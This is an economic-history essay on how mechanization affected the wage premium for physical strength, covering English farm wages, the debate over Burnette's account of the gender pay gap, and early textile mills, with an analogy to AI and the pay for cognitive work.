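# What the fall in the wage premium for physical strength predicts for cognitive work

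## What a wage premium for strength is and how a machine can remove it

The strength premium is the extra pay a worker gets for being stronger, with other abilities held equal. For most of history, workers who could lift, haul or dig more than others could often earn more. Mechanization is the replacement of human or animal muscle with machines that run on water, steam, fuel or electricity. Machines have since taken over most of the work that rewarded strength, though the energy historian Smil (2017), in *Preindustrial Prime Movers and Fuels*, judges that muscle remained the main source of mechanical power for most of humanity until the middle of the twentieth century.

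With artificial intelligence, computers now do a growing share of the work that used to need human reasoning. If machines lowered the wage premium for strength, they might also lower the premium for cognitive ability. How good the comparison is depends on how far and how quickly the pay for strength fell, and both are disputed.

Part of the dispute comes from confusing four quantities that can move in opposite directions. The first is the price of strength, which is what the market pays for one more unit of it. Economists call this a skill price, and they use the term for any ability, including dexterity and reasoning. The second is the number of jobs that need strength. The third is the wages of strong people, which include what they earn for their other abilities. The fourth is the wages of manual workers, which also depend on danger, training, unions and how many people are willing to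 do the work.

*Brain versus Brawn* (Rendall, 2017) charted American occupations by their intellectual and physical requirements, which economists call brain and brawn, and weighted each occupation by its employment. Occupations with high brawn requirements were common in 1960 and had largely disappeared by 2010. This is good evidence that the economy used less muscle per worker, but it doesn't show that the wage premium for strength fell. If the people able and willing to do heavy work left the market as fast as the jobs disappeared, employers filling the remaining jobs could be paying as much extra for strength as before.

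### The wage equation

A simple equation keeps these quantities apart:

wage = (price of cognition × cognition) + (price of strength × strength)

This is the two-ability case of a model that Heckman (2023) sets out for any number of traits in *Efficiency Units, Elementary Hedonic Models (Gorman and Lancaster) With and Without Bundling*. Each trait's price equals its marginal product, which is the extra output from one more unit of the trait.

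Suppose two workers both have cognition of 10, but one has strength of 10 and the other has strength of 6. The table shows their wages under three sets of prices.

| | Price of cognition | Price of strength | Stronger worker | Weaker worker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 20 | 16 | 4 (25%) |
| Strength cheaper, cognition dearer | 2 | 0.25 | 22.5 | 21.5 | 1 (5%) |
| Cognition dearer, strength unchanged | 2 | 1 | 30 | 26 | 4 (15%) |

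In the second row, the stronger worker earns 12.5% more than at the start, but the weaker worker earns about 34% more, so the premium has nearly gone. A historian who looked only at the wages of strong people might miss this and conclude that strength had kept its value.

In the third row, a unit of strength still adds exactly 1 to the wage, but the percentage gap has dropped from 25 to 15 because both workers now earn more for cognition. Most wage studies report percentages, so they can show a falling premium for strength even when its price is unchanged. In Heckman's notation, one more unit of an ability raises the logarithm of the wage by the ability's price divided by the wage, so growth in any other part of pay shrinks the measured premium.

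The equation also assumes that strength has the same price in every sector, and there is reason to doubt that. Workers cannot sell their strength to one employer and their judgment to another, so a firm that hires a person buys the whole bundle. Heckman shows that if people could sell their abilities separately, competition would equalize the price of each ability across sectors. Because they can't, strength can be worth more in one sector than in another, and each worker goes where the bundle pays best. *The Importance of Bundling in a Gorman-Lancaster Model of Earnings* (Heckman and Scheinkman, 1987) tested this idea on American data and rejected the hypothesis that each ability has a uniform price across sectors.

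This matters for mechanization because it reaches industries at different times. Suppose factories pay the prices in the second row of the table, while building sites, still without machines, pay 1 for cognition and 1.5 for strength. The stronger worker would earn 22.5 in the factory and 25 on the site, and the weaker would earn 21.5 in the factory and 19 on the site. If each takes the better-paid job, the stronger worker goes to the site, the weaker goes to the factory, and the stronger still earns 3.5 more. A single national figure for the strength premium averages over many such choices.

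The price of strength can also fall without any new machine. When a sector that uses a lot of strength shrinks, for example because spending shifts from coal to insurance, it releases more strength relative to cognition than the growing sectors were using. Employers in the growing sectors will absorb it only if the price of strength falls relative to that of cognition.

### Why a machine caps the price of muscle

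No employer will pay a person more for a piece of work than a machine would charge, so to speak, for doing the same piece equally well. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, states the point formally for an economy with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labor, Q is computing resources, and α is the quantity of computing needed to replace one unit of human work. The two terms add, so a unit of labor is worth the α units of computing that it saves. Pay can sit below that ceiling, and where people and machines do the same work side by side it settles at the ceiling. It does not go to zero, because the machine costs something to run. The argument carries over to muscle if Q stands for motors and energy, and Restrepo himself reads Q as a bundle of energy and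 computing when the work is physical.

The ceiling for muscle is very low. In 1798 the physicist Charles-Augustin de Coulomb compared several kinds of daily labor, including that of porters who carried 68 kg of wood up 12 meters, 66 times a day. Later measurements confirmed his range, and Smil concludes that most adult men can sustain 75 to 120 watts of useful work. Over eight hours, 75 watts comes to 0.6 kilowatt-hours. American customers paid an average of 14.87 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), so a day of steady muscle power is worth about 9 cents, or 11 cents at the household rate and 6 at the industrial rate. A day at 120 watts is worth about 14 cents at the average rate.

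An employer who pays $15 an hour spends $120 on an eight-hour day, more than a thousand times the cost of the electricity. Motors, maintenance and energy losses make the machine somewhat more expensive to use, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

Most of the gap exists because heavy work seldom took only muscle. Coulomb's porters did about 1.1 megajoules of work a day, which a motor could now supply for under 5 cents, but they also had to keep their footing, balance the load and put it down in the right place. In the wage equation, they were selling cognition and dexterity along with strength, and a cheap source of power caps only the strength term. Draft horses supplied little but muscle, and a few human jobs came close to that. Smil describes men walking inside treadwheels to drive cranes and pumps, and the punkhawallahs of India, who pulled a cord for hours to move a ceiling fan. An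 engine or electric motor could do nearly everything those workers did.

Cheap energy caps the wage premium for strength only once a machine can deliver power where the work is, whether in a ship's hold, up a staircase or on a muddy field. Until then, the alternative to a strong worker is another person or an animal, and Coulomb noted that people need less room than animals and are easier to transport.

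Finally, employers may want force more than energy. Only so many people can grip a heavy stone at once, so a crew of weaker people cannot always replace a few strong ones. Pulleys reduce the force each worker needs, without any engine. In one arrangement Smil describes, a worker can raise a 200 kg stone with 25 kg of force, but must haul in 80 meters of rope to lift it 10 meters. The worker still supplies all the energy, but a much weaker person can now do the job, more slowly. The premium for strength can therefore shrink even though no machine has taken over anyone's work.

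### Substitutes and complements

The machines described so far are substitutes for muscle, meaning that they lower its value. Machines can also be complements that raise its value, depending on how the two combine in production. If output is the sum of machine work and muscle work, cheaper machines lower the price of muscle. If output is the square root of machines times muscle, quadrupling the machines doubles the marginal product of muscle, and strong workers gain. In Restrepo's account of the transition to artificial general intelligence, computing and human skill multiply each other's value until computing can do all the work essential to growth, after which their contributions add.

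During industrialization, steam cranes displaced the treadwheel, but the early factories and railways needed coal and iron. Smil finds that the first phases of industrialization increased the demand for human labor, some of it extremely heavy work in mines and ironworks. An engine could thus substitute for the man in the treadwheel and complement the man who dug its coal. Knowing that machines replaced muscle is therefore not enough to predict a worker's pay.

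Economists often leave the degree of substitution open and let data decide it. Rendall combines brain and brawn in what economists call a constant-elasticity production function:

output = [a × brain^ρ + (1 − a) × brawn^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a sets the weight on brain, and 1/(1 − ρ) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap one input for the other when relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, a technology that makes brain more productive shifts demand away from brawn. If it is below 1, the same technology makes brawn the scarce input and raises its relative price.

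### Measuring strength without observing it

Payroll records and household surveys rarely include how much a person can lift, and Rendall reports that no good dataset of individuals' brain and brawn exists. So researchers use proxies, all of which also reflect something other than strength.

Many studies compare men with women. Rendall's model assumes that women have less brawn on average and about the same brain. But men's and women's pay also differs because of discrimination, hours, schooling and experience. To test discrimination as an explanation, Rendall removed the strength difference from her model and let wage discrimination decline steadily instead. The model could still reproduce the narrowing of the American gender wage gap after 1960, but not its timing, since the gap narrowed slowly at first and faster from the 1980s. A narrowing gap is therefore weak evidence that the price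 of strength fell unless the timing also fits. Strength can also affect pay indirectly, through schooling. *Human Capital Investment and the Gender Division of Labor in a Brawn-Based Economy* (Pitt, Rosenzweig and Hassan, 2012) tries to explain why better health has little effect on wages but a large effect on girls' schooling. In its model, men and women differ in brawn and in how much nutrition adds to it, so part of a pay gap today may result from schooling choices made years earlier.

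Age is another proxy for strength, which rises into early adulthood and later declines. But workers also gain experience as they age, so a steady wage at fifty may combine less pay for strength with more pay for know-how.

Taller people earn more in many countries, but researchers disagree about why. *Stature and Status* (Case and Paxson, 2008) used American and British data and attributed a large portion of the height premium to cognitive ability, because taller children score higher on tests. *The Height Premium in Earnings* (Lundborg, Nystedt and Rooth, 2009) linked Swedish military enlistment tests to men's later earnings and found that accounting for physical capacity cut the premium by about 80 percent. Its measure of physical capacity drew on maximum oxygen uptake, which is closer to endurance than to lifting power. A later version, *Height and Earnings* (Lundborg, Nystedt and Rooth,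 2014), attributed part of the premium to muscular strength, along with cognitive skills, noncognitive skills and family background. A substantial premium remained, which came from the low earnings of very short men.

Even in poorer countries, where more jobs are physical, a height premium on its own is little evidence of a wage premium for strength. Vogl's *Height, Skills, and Labor Market Outcomes in Mexico* found that taller workers get more schooling and go into occupations that need more intelligence and less strength, which accounts for roughly half of their higher pay. *What Does Stunting Really Mean?*, a review of research on child growth, cites a study of a largely agricultural population in Guatemala in which intellectual human capital raised income and physical human capital did not.

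The remaining option is to rate jobs instead of people. The Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT), a US government publication, rated more than 12,000 occupations on what they required, with strength on a scale from sedentary to very heavy. Economists combine such ratings with pay data in a hedonic wage regression, a method that infers skill prices from pay differences between jobs with different requirements. Bacolod and Blum (2005), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, show the steps. They gave each worker in a large national survey the ratings of his or her occupation, and then estimated for each year

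ln(wage) = γ × job requirements + β × personal characteristics + error

The personal characteristics include age, sex, race, education and region. The coefficient γ for strength is the proportional difference in pay that goes with a job one unit heavier, holding the job's other requirements fixed. Multiplying γ by the average wage gives the price of strength. The full version also lets the value of one skill depend on the others. The other requirements have to be held fixed because heavy jobs tend to need less cognition, so strength appears to lower pay when cognition is left out. With cognition and motor skill (dexterity and coordination) included, Bacolod and Blum found no significant price for strength in the United States between 1968 and 1990.

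Bacolod and Blum call job ratings "at best proxies" for workers' own skills. If people in heavy jobs are stronger than the job demands, while people in light jobs are not, the estimated price of strength is too high. Bacolod and Blum rely mainly on changes over time, which remain valid as long as that mismatch stays constant. Their method also assumes that occupations vary enough for every worker to find one that uses all of his or her skills, which is hard to reconcile with Heckman and Scheinkman's rejection of uniform prices. Some of what looks like pay for strength may also be pay for risk, because heavy jobs are often dangerous. Firefighters, stevedores and mine workers are all among the ten most physically demanding occupations on Bacolod and Blum's list.

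The main problem with using the ratings to study mechanization is that they change slowly. The 1991 revision of the DOT updated only 2,453 of its 12,742 occupations. Bacolod and Blum got similar results from the occupations whose ratings had stayed the same, but this is reassuring only if the work in those occupations had also stayed the same. If a warehouse bought forklifts and its loaders kept their "heavy" rating, the regression would count the pay for driving a forklift as pay for strength.

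## Farm work before mechanization: what strength was worth

Between about 1750 and 1850, English farms still relied on human and animal muscle, and their account books record what farmers paid for a day's work. The books don't record each worker's strength, so historians have mostly argued about how women's pay compared with men's and what besides strength explains the gap.

### The gap in day wages

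In Yorkshire in 1770, male farm laborers earned 12 pence a day and women earned 5. The economic historian Joyce Burnette lists seven such wage pairs from different counties between 1770 and 1838, in which women earned from 38 percent of the male wage (Hertfordshire, 1789) to 50 percent (Cumberland in 1833 and Worcester in 1838). Nicola Verdon compared 32 counties and found a similar range, from a third to a half, according to Burnette's (2003) review of Verdon's *Rural Women Workers in Nineteenth-Century England*.

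Day wages exaggerate the pay gap between men and women, because men usually worked 12 hours and women closer to 10. Per hour, women in Burnette's seven counties earned about 46 to 60 percent as much as men. Farm servants, who lived with the farmer and worked on yearly contracts, received much of their pay as food and lodging. In Yorkshire in 1821, a male servant received £16 10s in cash and £27 in kind, and a female servant £7 and £18. Her cash wage was 42 percent of his, but her total pay was 57 percent. Some of his extra £9 of board presumably covered the additional food that a larger body and heavier work require, so that part did not reward him for his strength.

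Humphries and Weisdorf (2015), in *The Wages of Women in England, 1260–1850*, assembled a much longer record of unskilled women's daily wages and compared it with an existing series for male farm laborers. The ratios below come from their averages.

| Decade | Men (pence a day) | Women (pence a day) | Women's wage ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1390s | 3.09 | 2.77 | 0.90 |
| 1490s | 3.62 | 2.48 | 0.69 |
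| 1590s | 7.17 | 2.95 | 0.41 |
| 1690s | 9.63 | 5.79 | 0.60 |
| 1750s | 10.97 | 6.31 | 0.58 |
| 1790s | 15.65 | 7.53 | 0.48 |
| 1840s | 20.82 | 6.66 | 0.32 |

Some of these averages rest on few records (ten for women in the 1390s, 50 in the 1840s), and the mix of places and tasks changes. But the swings are too large and last too long to be noise. The ratio was at least 0.59 in every decade between 1260 and 1500, and at most 0.46 between 1550 and 1600. Men were presumably no stronger relative to women in 1590 than in 1390, so either the price of strength rose a great deal or something other than strength was pushing women's pay down.

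Women's relative pay fell after 1750 partly because they lost other work. Humphries and Weisdorf note that the pay gap began to widen just as spinning machines were destroying the earnings of women who spun by hand. Using a sample of 84 farms, Burnette (2004) found in *The wages and employment of female day-labourers in English agriculture, 1740–1850* that women's relative pay fell between 1750 and 1850 everywhere except the industrial north west, where factories drew women off the land. In Buckinghamshire, where lace-making and straw-plaiting were thriving in 1813, female servants earned 91 percent as much as male ones. Women there were surely not much stronger than women elsewhere, so the likely reason is that they had other work available.

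Pay also depended on the type of contract. Humphries and Weisdorf found that women hired by the year earned about 73 percent of a male day laborer's wage in the 1750s and 86 percent in the 1840s, counting the value of their board. Over the same period, the relative pay of women hired by the day fell. The comparison is loose because the men were hired by the day, while the women were in annual service, many as domestic servants. Still, it suggests that being free to work full-time added a lot to a woman's pay, regardless of her strength.

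### Heavy tasks and busy seasons

A direct way to price strength is to compare the pay for heavy and light tasks done by the same kind of worker. Humphries and Weisdorf quote accounts that allow a few such comparisons among women. In 1567–68, builders at New Haven, near Chester, paid women 3 pence a day to move stones, when women's day work in England averaged 2.85 pence. Eleven women who sheared sheep for William Brereton of Malpas in 1530 got 4 pence a day, about twice the average for women at the time. Goody Currell, who weeded a field near Oxford in 1759, earned 4 pence when the average was above 6.

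Women earned little for weeding, which is light work, as we would expect if strength earned a premium. But they earned hardly more than the average for moving stones, and double for shearing, which takes skill as well as a firm grip. These are single entries from different regions, so they are weak evidence, but they make it hard to assume that farmers and builders always paid women more for heavier work.

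Harvest work paid better largely because so much of it had to be done at once. In *Seasonal Patterns of Agricultural Day-Labour at Eight English Farms*, Burnette (2018) found that between 1835 and 1844 employment on the farms peaked at 40 to 190 percent above its yearly average, in most cases at the hay or corn harvest. Even light harvest work could earn a high rate. In 1561 the justices of Buckinghamshire set a maximum wage of 5 pence a day, without food, for women who raked hay and piled it into heaps. That was about 75 percent more than women's average pay outside the harvest, although women often earned less than the maximum. Comparing a mower's high wage in July with a weeder's wage in April therefore doesn't isolate the price of strength, because the mower's wage also reflected the seasonal demand for workers.

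Harvest tools give clearer evidence. Women commonly reaped wheat with the sickle but rarely used the heavier scythe, although the Earl of Bath's household accounts for 1649 include ten days of mowing by "Peter Hearder's wife". During the nineteenth century the scythe replaced the sickle in the wheat harvest, and women lost harvest work. The scythe was an old tool that needed less labor per acre but left more grain on the ground, so farmers switched to it when grain became cheaper relative to wages. The switch saved labor but raised the demand for strength, decades before machines did most of the reaping.

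### Burnette's case for strength

The fullest account of why women earned less is Burnette's *Gender, Work and Wages in Industrial Revolution Britain* (2008). She argues that employers paid women less because women produced less. In her account, many jobs needed strength and few people had a lot of it, so employers bid up the pay of those who did. Women had less strength on average. They also bore and breastfed children, and birth rates were high, so they worked fewer hours and tended to take work they could combine with child care.

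Burnette argues that dividing jobs between the sexes narrowed the pay gap, a claim that surprised many historians. Suppose a woman can dig half as much ditch in a day as a man but can weed nearly as much ground. If both dig, she earns half his wage. If she weeds instead, her wage is closer to his, and the farmer gets more ditch and more weeding from the same two people. Burnette concludes that where competition was strong, it moved women into the jobs in which strength mattered least and so raised their incomes. If she is right, the pay gap would have been wider if everyone had done the same heavy work.

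In *An Investigation of the Female–Male Wage Gap during the Industrial Revolution in Britain* (1997), she corrected the recorded wages for errors such as ignoring women's shorter days, and found that the smaller gap that remained was consistent with differences in what men and women produced. Evidence from piece rates also supports her view. Employers who paid by output very rarely paid women a lower rate than men for identical work, and even a critic, Minoletti (2009), accepts this in *A Spirited, Albeit Flawed, Attack on Custom*. When piece rates are equal, a weaker worker earns less only because she finishes less.

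Equal piece rates rule out one kind of discrimination, but they can't show that employers gave women a fair chance at the better-paid tasks. Burnette tested for such barriers in agriculture and found none. In her account, farmers switched between hiring men and women as wages changed. She found barriers outside agriculture, which she attributes mainly to male workers protecting their pay. When the Glasgow mill owner James Dunlop hired only women as spinners, at the rates other mills paid men, male spinners beat the women and set fire to the mill, and he gave in.

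Child care is a weaker explanation for women's low day wages. At the end of the eighteenth century, minding a child cost about a shilling a week, a quarter of what a woman earned on a farm. That cost might well keep a mother at home, but it gave a farmer no reason to pay her less on the days she came. It better explains why women outside the harvest averaged about four days a week while men commonly worked six, and why working wives earned only about 28 percent as much as their husbands over the year. Child care could lower the day wage only indirectly, for example by shortening the working day, interrupting a woman's experience or tying her to employers close to home.

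### Custom, power and household dependence

In 2009 the journal *Social Science History* held a roundtable on Burnette's book. One contributor, Pamela Sharpe, belonged to the group of feminist historians the book argues against. In *The Significance of Brawn*, she observed that Burnette sets out to explain why men's pay was so high, while her own concern is why women's was so low. Trying to explain men's high pay naturally leads a historian to look for something men had more of, such as strength, while trying to explain women's low pay leads to a search for whatever let employers pay them less than their work was worth.

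Historians who take the second view usually begin with custom and women's dependence on men. Sonya Rose argues that employers could pay women low wages because people saw them as supplementary earners who relied on a husband or father. Minoletti (2011), in *The Importance of Ideology*, recounts a similar argument by Deborah Valenze, that employers saw no need to offer women a living wage. Jane Humphries (2009), in *The Gender Gap in Wages*, set this cultural explanation against the economists' view that competition removes any pay difference that productivity doesn't justify. Her subtitle adds a third possibility, "market power in pursuit of profits", in which employers underpay women because it is profitable and women have no better options.

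Burnette responds to the argument from custom by saying that people invented customs to justify patterns of work that economic forces had already produced. She cites Frederick Carver, a lace warehouse owner who told a parliamentary committee in 1876 that his firm objected as a rule to employing married women, though one of its departments employed 49. She also points out that customary wages shouldn't change much, but women's wages did. Verdon had treated steady day wages for women as a sign of custom, but Burnette replied that they were steady only in Norfolk. In Yorkshire they rose from 6 pence in 1796 to 10 in 1818 and 12 in 1851.

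In a review of the book, Julie Marfany (2010) proposed the better test of whether women's wages changed as fast as men's. In the series compiled by Humphries and Weisdorf, men's day wages rose by 111 percent from the 1750s to the 1810s, while women's rose by only 54 percent. From the 1810s to the 1840s, men's wages fell by 10 percent and women's by 31 percent. Custom may have slowed the rise in women's wages, but a wage fixed by custom should also have been slow to fall. Shrinking demand for women's work explains both periods better.

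Marfany also asks why strength commanded a premium when dexterity didn't. This is a serious problem for Burnette, who accepts that many jobs needed dexterity and that women had as much of it as men. In the late eighteenth century, women in Bedford could use their dexterity to make 6 shillings a week from lace, about 50 percent more than they could earn on a farm. But a male farm laborer in Warwickshire in 1797 made 14 pence a day, or 7 shillings for a six-day week. Strength does not explain why a woman with a craft that took years to learn earned less than a man without one. Lace-makers may have earned less because they were plentiful, having few other choices, or because buyers and employers undervalued women's work.

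Employers' market power is probably the hardest objection to dismiss for farm work. A married woman could seldom walk far for a job, and a village might have only a few farmers who were hiring. Such an employer can pay a worker less than she produces without losing her to a rival. Minoletti notes that Burnette rejects this possibility using data from the twentieth century, when transport was much better and markets were more connected. He cites Henry Ashworth, a cotton manufacturer who stayed in business in a very competitive trade while keeping women's pay unusually low compared with men's to discourage married women from working. A new lace industry or factory in the district would also raise wages that market power had held down, so the high wages in Buckinghamshire are as consistent with market power as with Burnette's account.

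Burnette reports that a farmer generally paid the same daily wage to all the adult women he hired, however strong they were. This is hard to explain with a simple strength premium. If farmers were paying for strength, they were often paying for the average strength of a worker's sex, a practice economists call statistical discrimination. The pay gap between men and women may then reflect a premium for strength that even strong women could not earn.

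In *Strength and Power in the Industrial Revolution*, Claudia Goldin (2009) sees some similarity between the reasons women earned less then and the reasons they earn less now. She sees larger differences, however, because technology and the movement of work between sectors replaced "brawn" jobs with "brain" jobs. Strength can therefore explain a pay gap in 1800 much better than it explains a gap of the same size today.

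### Age, and the prices of enslaved people

Comparing men of different ages avoids the difficulties of comparing men with women. Burnette (2006), in *How skilled were English agricultural labourers in the early nineteenth century?*, matched the wage accounts of two farms in the 1830s and 1840s with census records to find each worker's age. Men's pay peaked between 30 and 35, earlier than it does for workers today. An early peak would be expected if farmers were paying for physical capacity. But before age 30, pay grew faster than strength does, so farmers were apparently also paying for what laborers had learned.

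In Burnette's wage profiles, boys of 16 earned about half of a man's wage, though they must have had well over half of a man's strength. The evidence from older workers is harder to interpret. In the textile mills of 1833, men's pay fell further from its peak with age than women's did, which Minoletti takes as a sign that strength mattered, but men's pay also had further to fall because its peak was higher.

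Slavery in the United States left another kind of record, the prices at which slaveholders bought, sold and rented out people. Surviving records of the New Orleans market cover sales from 1804 to 1862. A slaveholder had no reason to pay more for a man because he supported a family, but a difference in price by sex still doesn't isolate a difference in output. The purchase price covered everything the buyer expected to take from a person over a lifetime, and for a woman it included the children she might have, whom the buyer would also own. Her price relative to a man's could therefore overstate her relative output in the field. Prices also fell with age partly because fewer working years remained, so they could peak before strength did.

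The annual hire rate for an enslaved person is closer to a wage, but it has the opposite bias. The hirer usually had to provide food and clothing, and would pay only for output beyond that cost. If a man produced $100 a year, a woman $70, and each cost $30 to keep, their hire rates would be $70 and $40. Her hire rate would be only 57 percent of his, although she produced 70 percent as much. The crop also matters, because picking cotton depends more on quick fingers than on strength. And slaveholders forced people to work, so neither prices nor hire rates measure what those people could have earned in a free market.

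Researchers could measure the strength of individual workers on present-day farms, but the only firm figure from such farms to compare with the English ones is the Guatemalan result, which points to little or no premium.

### How much of the gap strength can explain

A rough calculation can put an upper limit on how much of the pay gap between men and women strength could explain. It assumes that women had about 60 percent of men's strength, which is in the range of modern measurements, and matched them in every other ability farmers paid for. A woman would then earn 80 percent as much per hour as a man if half of his pay was for strength, and 60 percent if all of it was. Women's actual hourly pay was 46 to 60 percent of men's. So even if farmers paid only for strength, it would explain roughly all of the smallest gap in that range but only part of the largest.

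Boys' pay lowers the limit. If a boy of 16 had at least two-thirds of a man's strength and earned half his wage, strength can't have made up more than three-quarters of a man's pay. Women would then have earned at least 70 percent as much as men. The late medieval wages suggest the effect could be much smaller, since women in the 1390s earned about 90 percent of the male day wage with similar tools, though that figure comes from very few records.

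On these assumptions, men's greater strength was worth between 10 and 40 percent extra pay and explains between a fifth and three-quarters of the hourly gap. The upper ends of both ranges are more plausible for the early nineteenth century, when the scythe was spreading, than for the fourteenth. The calculation assumes farmers paid for strength by the unit. It would understate the premium in jobs such as mowing, where a worker who can't handle the tool produces almost nothing, and overstate it wherever women had moved into light work, as Burnette argues most had.

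## Textile mills: machines that needed less muscle

Before about 1770, most British and American yarn came from spinning wheels in people's homes, and weavers made it into cloth on hand looms. By the 1830s factories had taken over spinning in Britain, with machines powered by water or steam. Many of the workers tending them were women, teenagers and children, whom farmers paid much less than men. If machines lowered the wage premium for strength anywhere in the early nineteenth century, the effect should be visible in the textile mills.

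### How the machines changed the work

Hand spinning took a little power and a lot of dexterity. The spinner often turned the wheel with a foot treadle while her fingers drew out the fibers and twisted them into thread. Marx (1867) pointed out in *Capital Volume One* that inventors mechanized the work of the fingers first. Even the earliest spinning jennies, from the 1760s, spun 12 to 18 threads at once, but a person still had to drive them by hand. Machines first took over part of the skilled work and left the muscular work to the spinner.

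A horse, a stream or an engine could replace a person whose only job was to turn a crank. Richard Arkwright's water frame, which mills began to use around 1770, ran on a water wheel. Rollers drew out the cotton and spindles twisted it, so workers mainly had to mend broken threads and replace full bobbins. The steam engine that James Watt patented in 1784 let owners build mills in towns, away from fast rivers.

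The spinning mule still required muscle. It spun fine thread on a row of spindles mounted on a moving carriage, which the spinner had to push back into place by hand. This took strength as well as skill, and mule spinners were mostly men. The self-acting mule, which mills began to adopt around 1830, moved the carriage itself. But Marx noted that in the 1860s, mills making fine thread still relied on the spinner to push the carriage.

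Weaving changed later. A handloom weaver pressed treadles to separate the threads, threw a shuttle between them and beat each new thread into place. The power loom did all of this, leaving its attendant to refill the shuttle and mend broken threads. Andrew Ure, a Glasgow professor and an enthusiast for factories, wrote in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835) that a power-loom weaver had "no muscular fatigue to sustain".

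The machines also cut the labor needed to make each pound of yarn. By Marx's figures, spinning 366 pounds of cotton took 27,000 hours of labor on spinning wheels and 150 hours on self-acting mules, a 180-fold reduction.

### Why mills hired women and children

Ure admired factory owners and Marx wanted to abolish them, but both thought machines let owners hire more women and children. Ure wrote that improvements in machinery constantly tended to cut the cost of labor "by substituting the industry of women and children for that of men". Marx thought that machinery removed the need for muscular power, so owners could employ weaker workers with more supple limbs. He expected men's pay to fall because an employer who hired the whole family no longer had to pay the father enough to support it.

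Mill owners had other reasons to replace men besides the reduced need for muscle. Ure complained that the more skillful a workman was, the more "self-willed and intractable" he became. He wanted to reduce factory work to watchfulness and dexterity, which young people learned quickly. Owners could also pay women and children less. One owner near Stockport expected self-acting mules to save him £50 a week, because he could dismiss nearly 40 male spinners who each earned about 25 shillings.

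That forecast proved mostly wrong across the industry. William Lazonick's *Industrial Relations and Technical Change* (1979) showed that men in Lancashire generally kept the job of running the self-acting mule, supervising the boys who mended the threads. If men had held the job mainly because they were strong enough to push the carriage, they should have lost it when the machine began to push the carriage itself. Their unions and their authority over the boys better explain why they kept it.

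The wage books of Arkwright's Lumford Mill in Derbyshire also suggest that strength wasn't the main reason men earned more in the mills. Tertzakian (2025), in *Segmentation and gender wage disparities in the early industrial workforce*, matched the books for 1786 to 1811 with baptism records to find the spinning workers' ages. Tertzakian found little sign that the mill paid girls less than boys, and children's weekly pay rose every year. The gap opened in adulthood, when women's wages stalled while men moved into better-paid jobs such as overseer. An overseer's job depends more on authority than on lifting, although men do become much stronger than women at about that age.

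In *Economic Change and Sex Discrimination in the Early English Cotton Factories*, Galbi (1994) also finds inherent differences between men and women a less convincing explanation than much of the literature suggests. He argues that employers carried discrimination over from older labor markets into the factories. If so, part of the pay gap between men and women in the mills predated the machines and had little to do with the work.

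Low pay could also keep people in heavy work that a machine or an animal could have done. Marx reported that women in England still sometimes hauled canal boats in place of horses. He wrote that mine owners turned to machinery only after the law banned women and young children from the mines. Americans had invented a machine for breaking stone, but English employers paid their stone-breakers so little that using it would have raised costs. These workers already earned less than the wage at which a machine would have been cheaper, so the option of using one did not affect their pay.

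### Women's pay in the American Northeast

The best wage evidence on women in early factories comes from the United States. Goldin and Sokoloff (1981), in *Women, Children, and Industrialization in the Early Republic*, started from the fact that northern farms mostly grew hay and grain and kept dairy cows. Women and children produced little on these farms compared with men, so they were cheap to hire. That gave manufacturers a reason to look for ways to employ them, and Goldin and Sokoloff expected the competition for their labor to raise women's and children's pay relative to men's.

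To test this, they sampled firms from the 1820 and 1850 censuses of manufactures and from the McLane Report, an 1832 Treasury survey. The 1820 census recorded only each firm's total wage bill, so they estimated how the bill per worker changed with the share of women and children in the workforce. If the bill per worker was lower at firms with more women, the size of the difference implied how much less women earned than men.

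| Year | New England: women's pay ÷ men's | Middle Atlantic: women's pay ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|
| 1815 | 0.29 (servants and farmhands) | no estimate |
| 1820 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 1832 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.41–0.43 |
| 1850 | 0.44–0.46 | 0.51–0.52 |

The ratio in American manufacturing reached 0.58 by 1885 and stayed near that level until at least 1960. Most of the rise from 0.30 in the Middle Atlantic states therefore happened in the thirty years before 1850.

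The 1815 figure is much less reliable than the others. It compares female domestic servants, who earned 50 cents a week in cash, with male farmhands, who earned about 87 cents a day and paid for their own board. Goldin and Sokoloff assumed that the servant's food and lodging were worth $1 a week, so two-thirds of her estimated pay is an assumption. If her board had been worth $1.50, the value they used for male laborers in 1832, the ratio would have been 0.38, and New England's rise between 1815 and 1820 would disappear. The increase in the Middle Atlantic doesn't depend on that assumption.

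Factories hired many women and children over the same period. Goldin and Sokoloff think that women and boys made up about 10 percent of the Northeast's manufacturing workers early in the century, and they estimate that the share was over 40 percent in 1832. Women and girls made up 73 percent of the workforce in cotton mills with more than 15 workers.

Their argument that technology was responsible rests on these shares. The share of women rose along with their relative pay until the 1830s, which suggests that new methods had made women more productive compared with men. If manufacturing had simply grown with the same methods, women's wages would have risen and employers would have responded by hiring relatively more men. After about 1840 women's share did fall while their relative pay held up or kept rising, as one would expect if industry was now growing with little further change in methods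 that favored women.

### Did the price of strength fall?

A fall in the price of strength can't account for this increase in women's relative pay. On the same assumptions as for English farms, pay for strength alone would put the ratio of women's pay to men's at 0.60, and the ratio would rise toward 1 as strength became cheaper. The Middle Atlantic ratio was below that range throughout, rising from 0.30 to about 0.51. Something besides strength must have held women's pay down in 1820, and the growth of manufacturing reduced its effect. Jobs such as mowing could again be an exception.

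Farm wages also suggest that women's work became more valuable, rather than men's strength less valuable. Goldin and Sokoloff quote the economist Henry Carey, who found that male farmhands earned about $9 a month plus board throughout the forty years to 1833, while women's wages nearly doubled. A fall in the value of strength alone would have lowered men's pay without raising women's.

Women also found work in trades that had not yet mechanized much, such as shoemaking. In 1850 the shoemaking workforce was 8 percent female in firms with up to five workers and 42 percent female in firms with more than 15. The larger firms had split the job into simple steps that people could learn without a seven-year apprenticeship. Owners therefore needed less craft skill, and this alone could raise the demand for women even if strength kept its value.

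In the agricultural South, women earned about 58 percent as much as men in 1860, a higher ratio than in northern factories ten years earlier. The South had few factories, but cotton picking needed quick fingers more than strength. Women's pay relative to men's depended heavily on the tasks available, whether or not those tasks used machines.

Boys gained even more than women. Their pay rose from about 15 percent of a man's on New England farms in 1815 to between 41 and 45 percent in the region's factories in 1832. We would expect this if strength lost value, but boys also lacked craft skills and had few other ways to earn. One manufacturer told the McLane survey that children under 16 were worth about the cost of their board and washing outside the factories.

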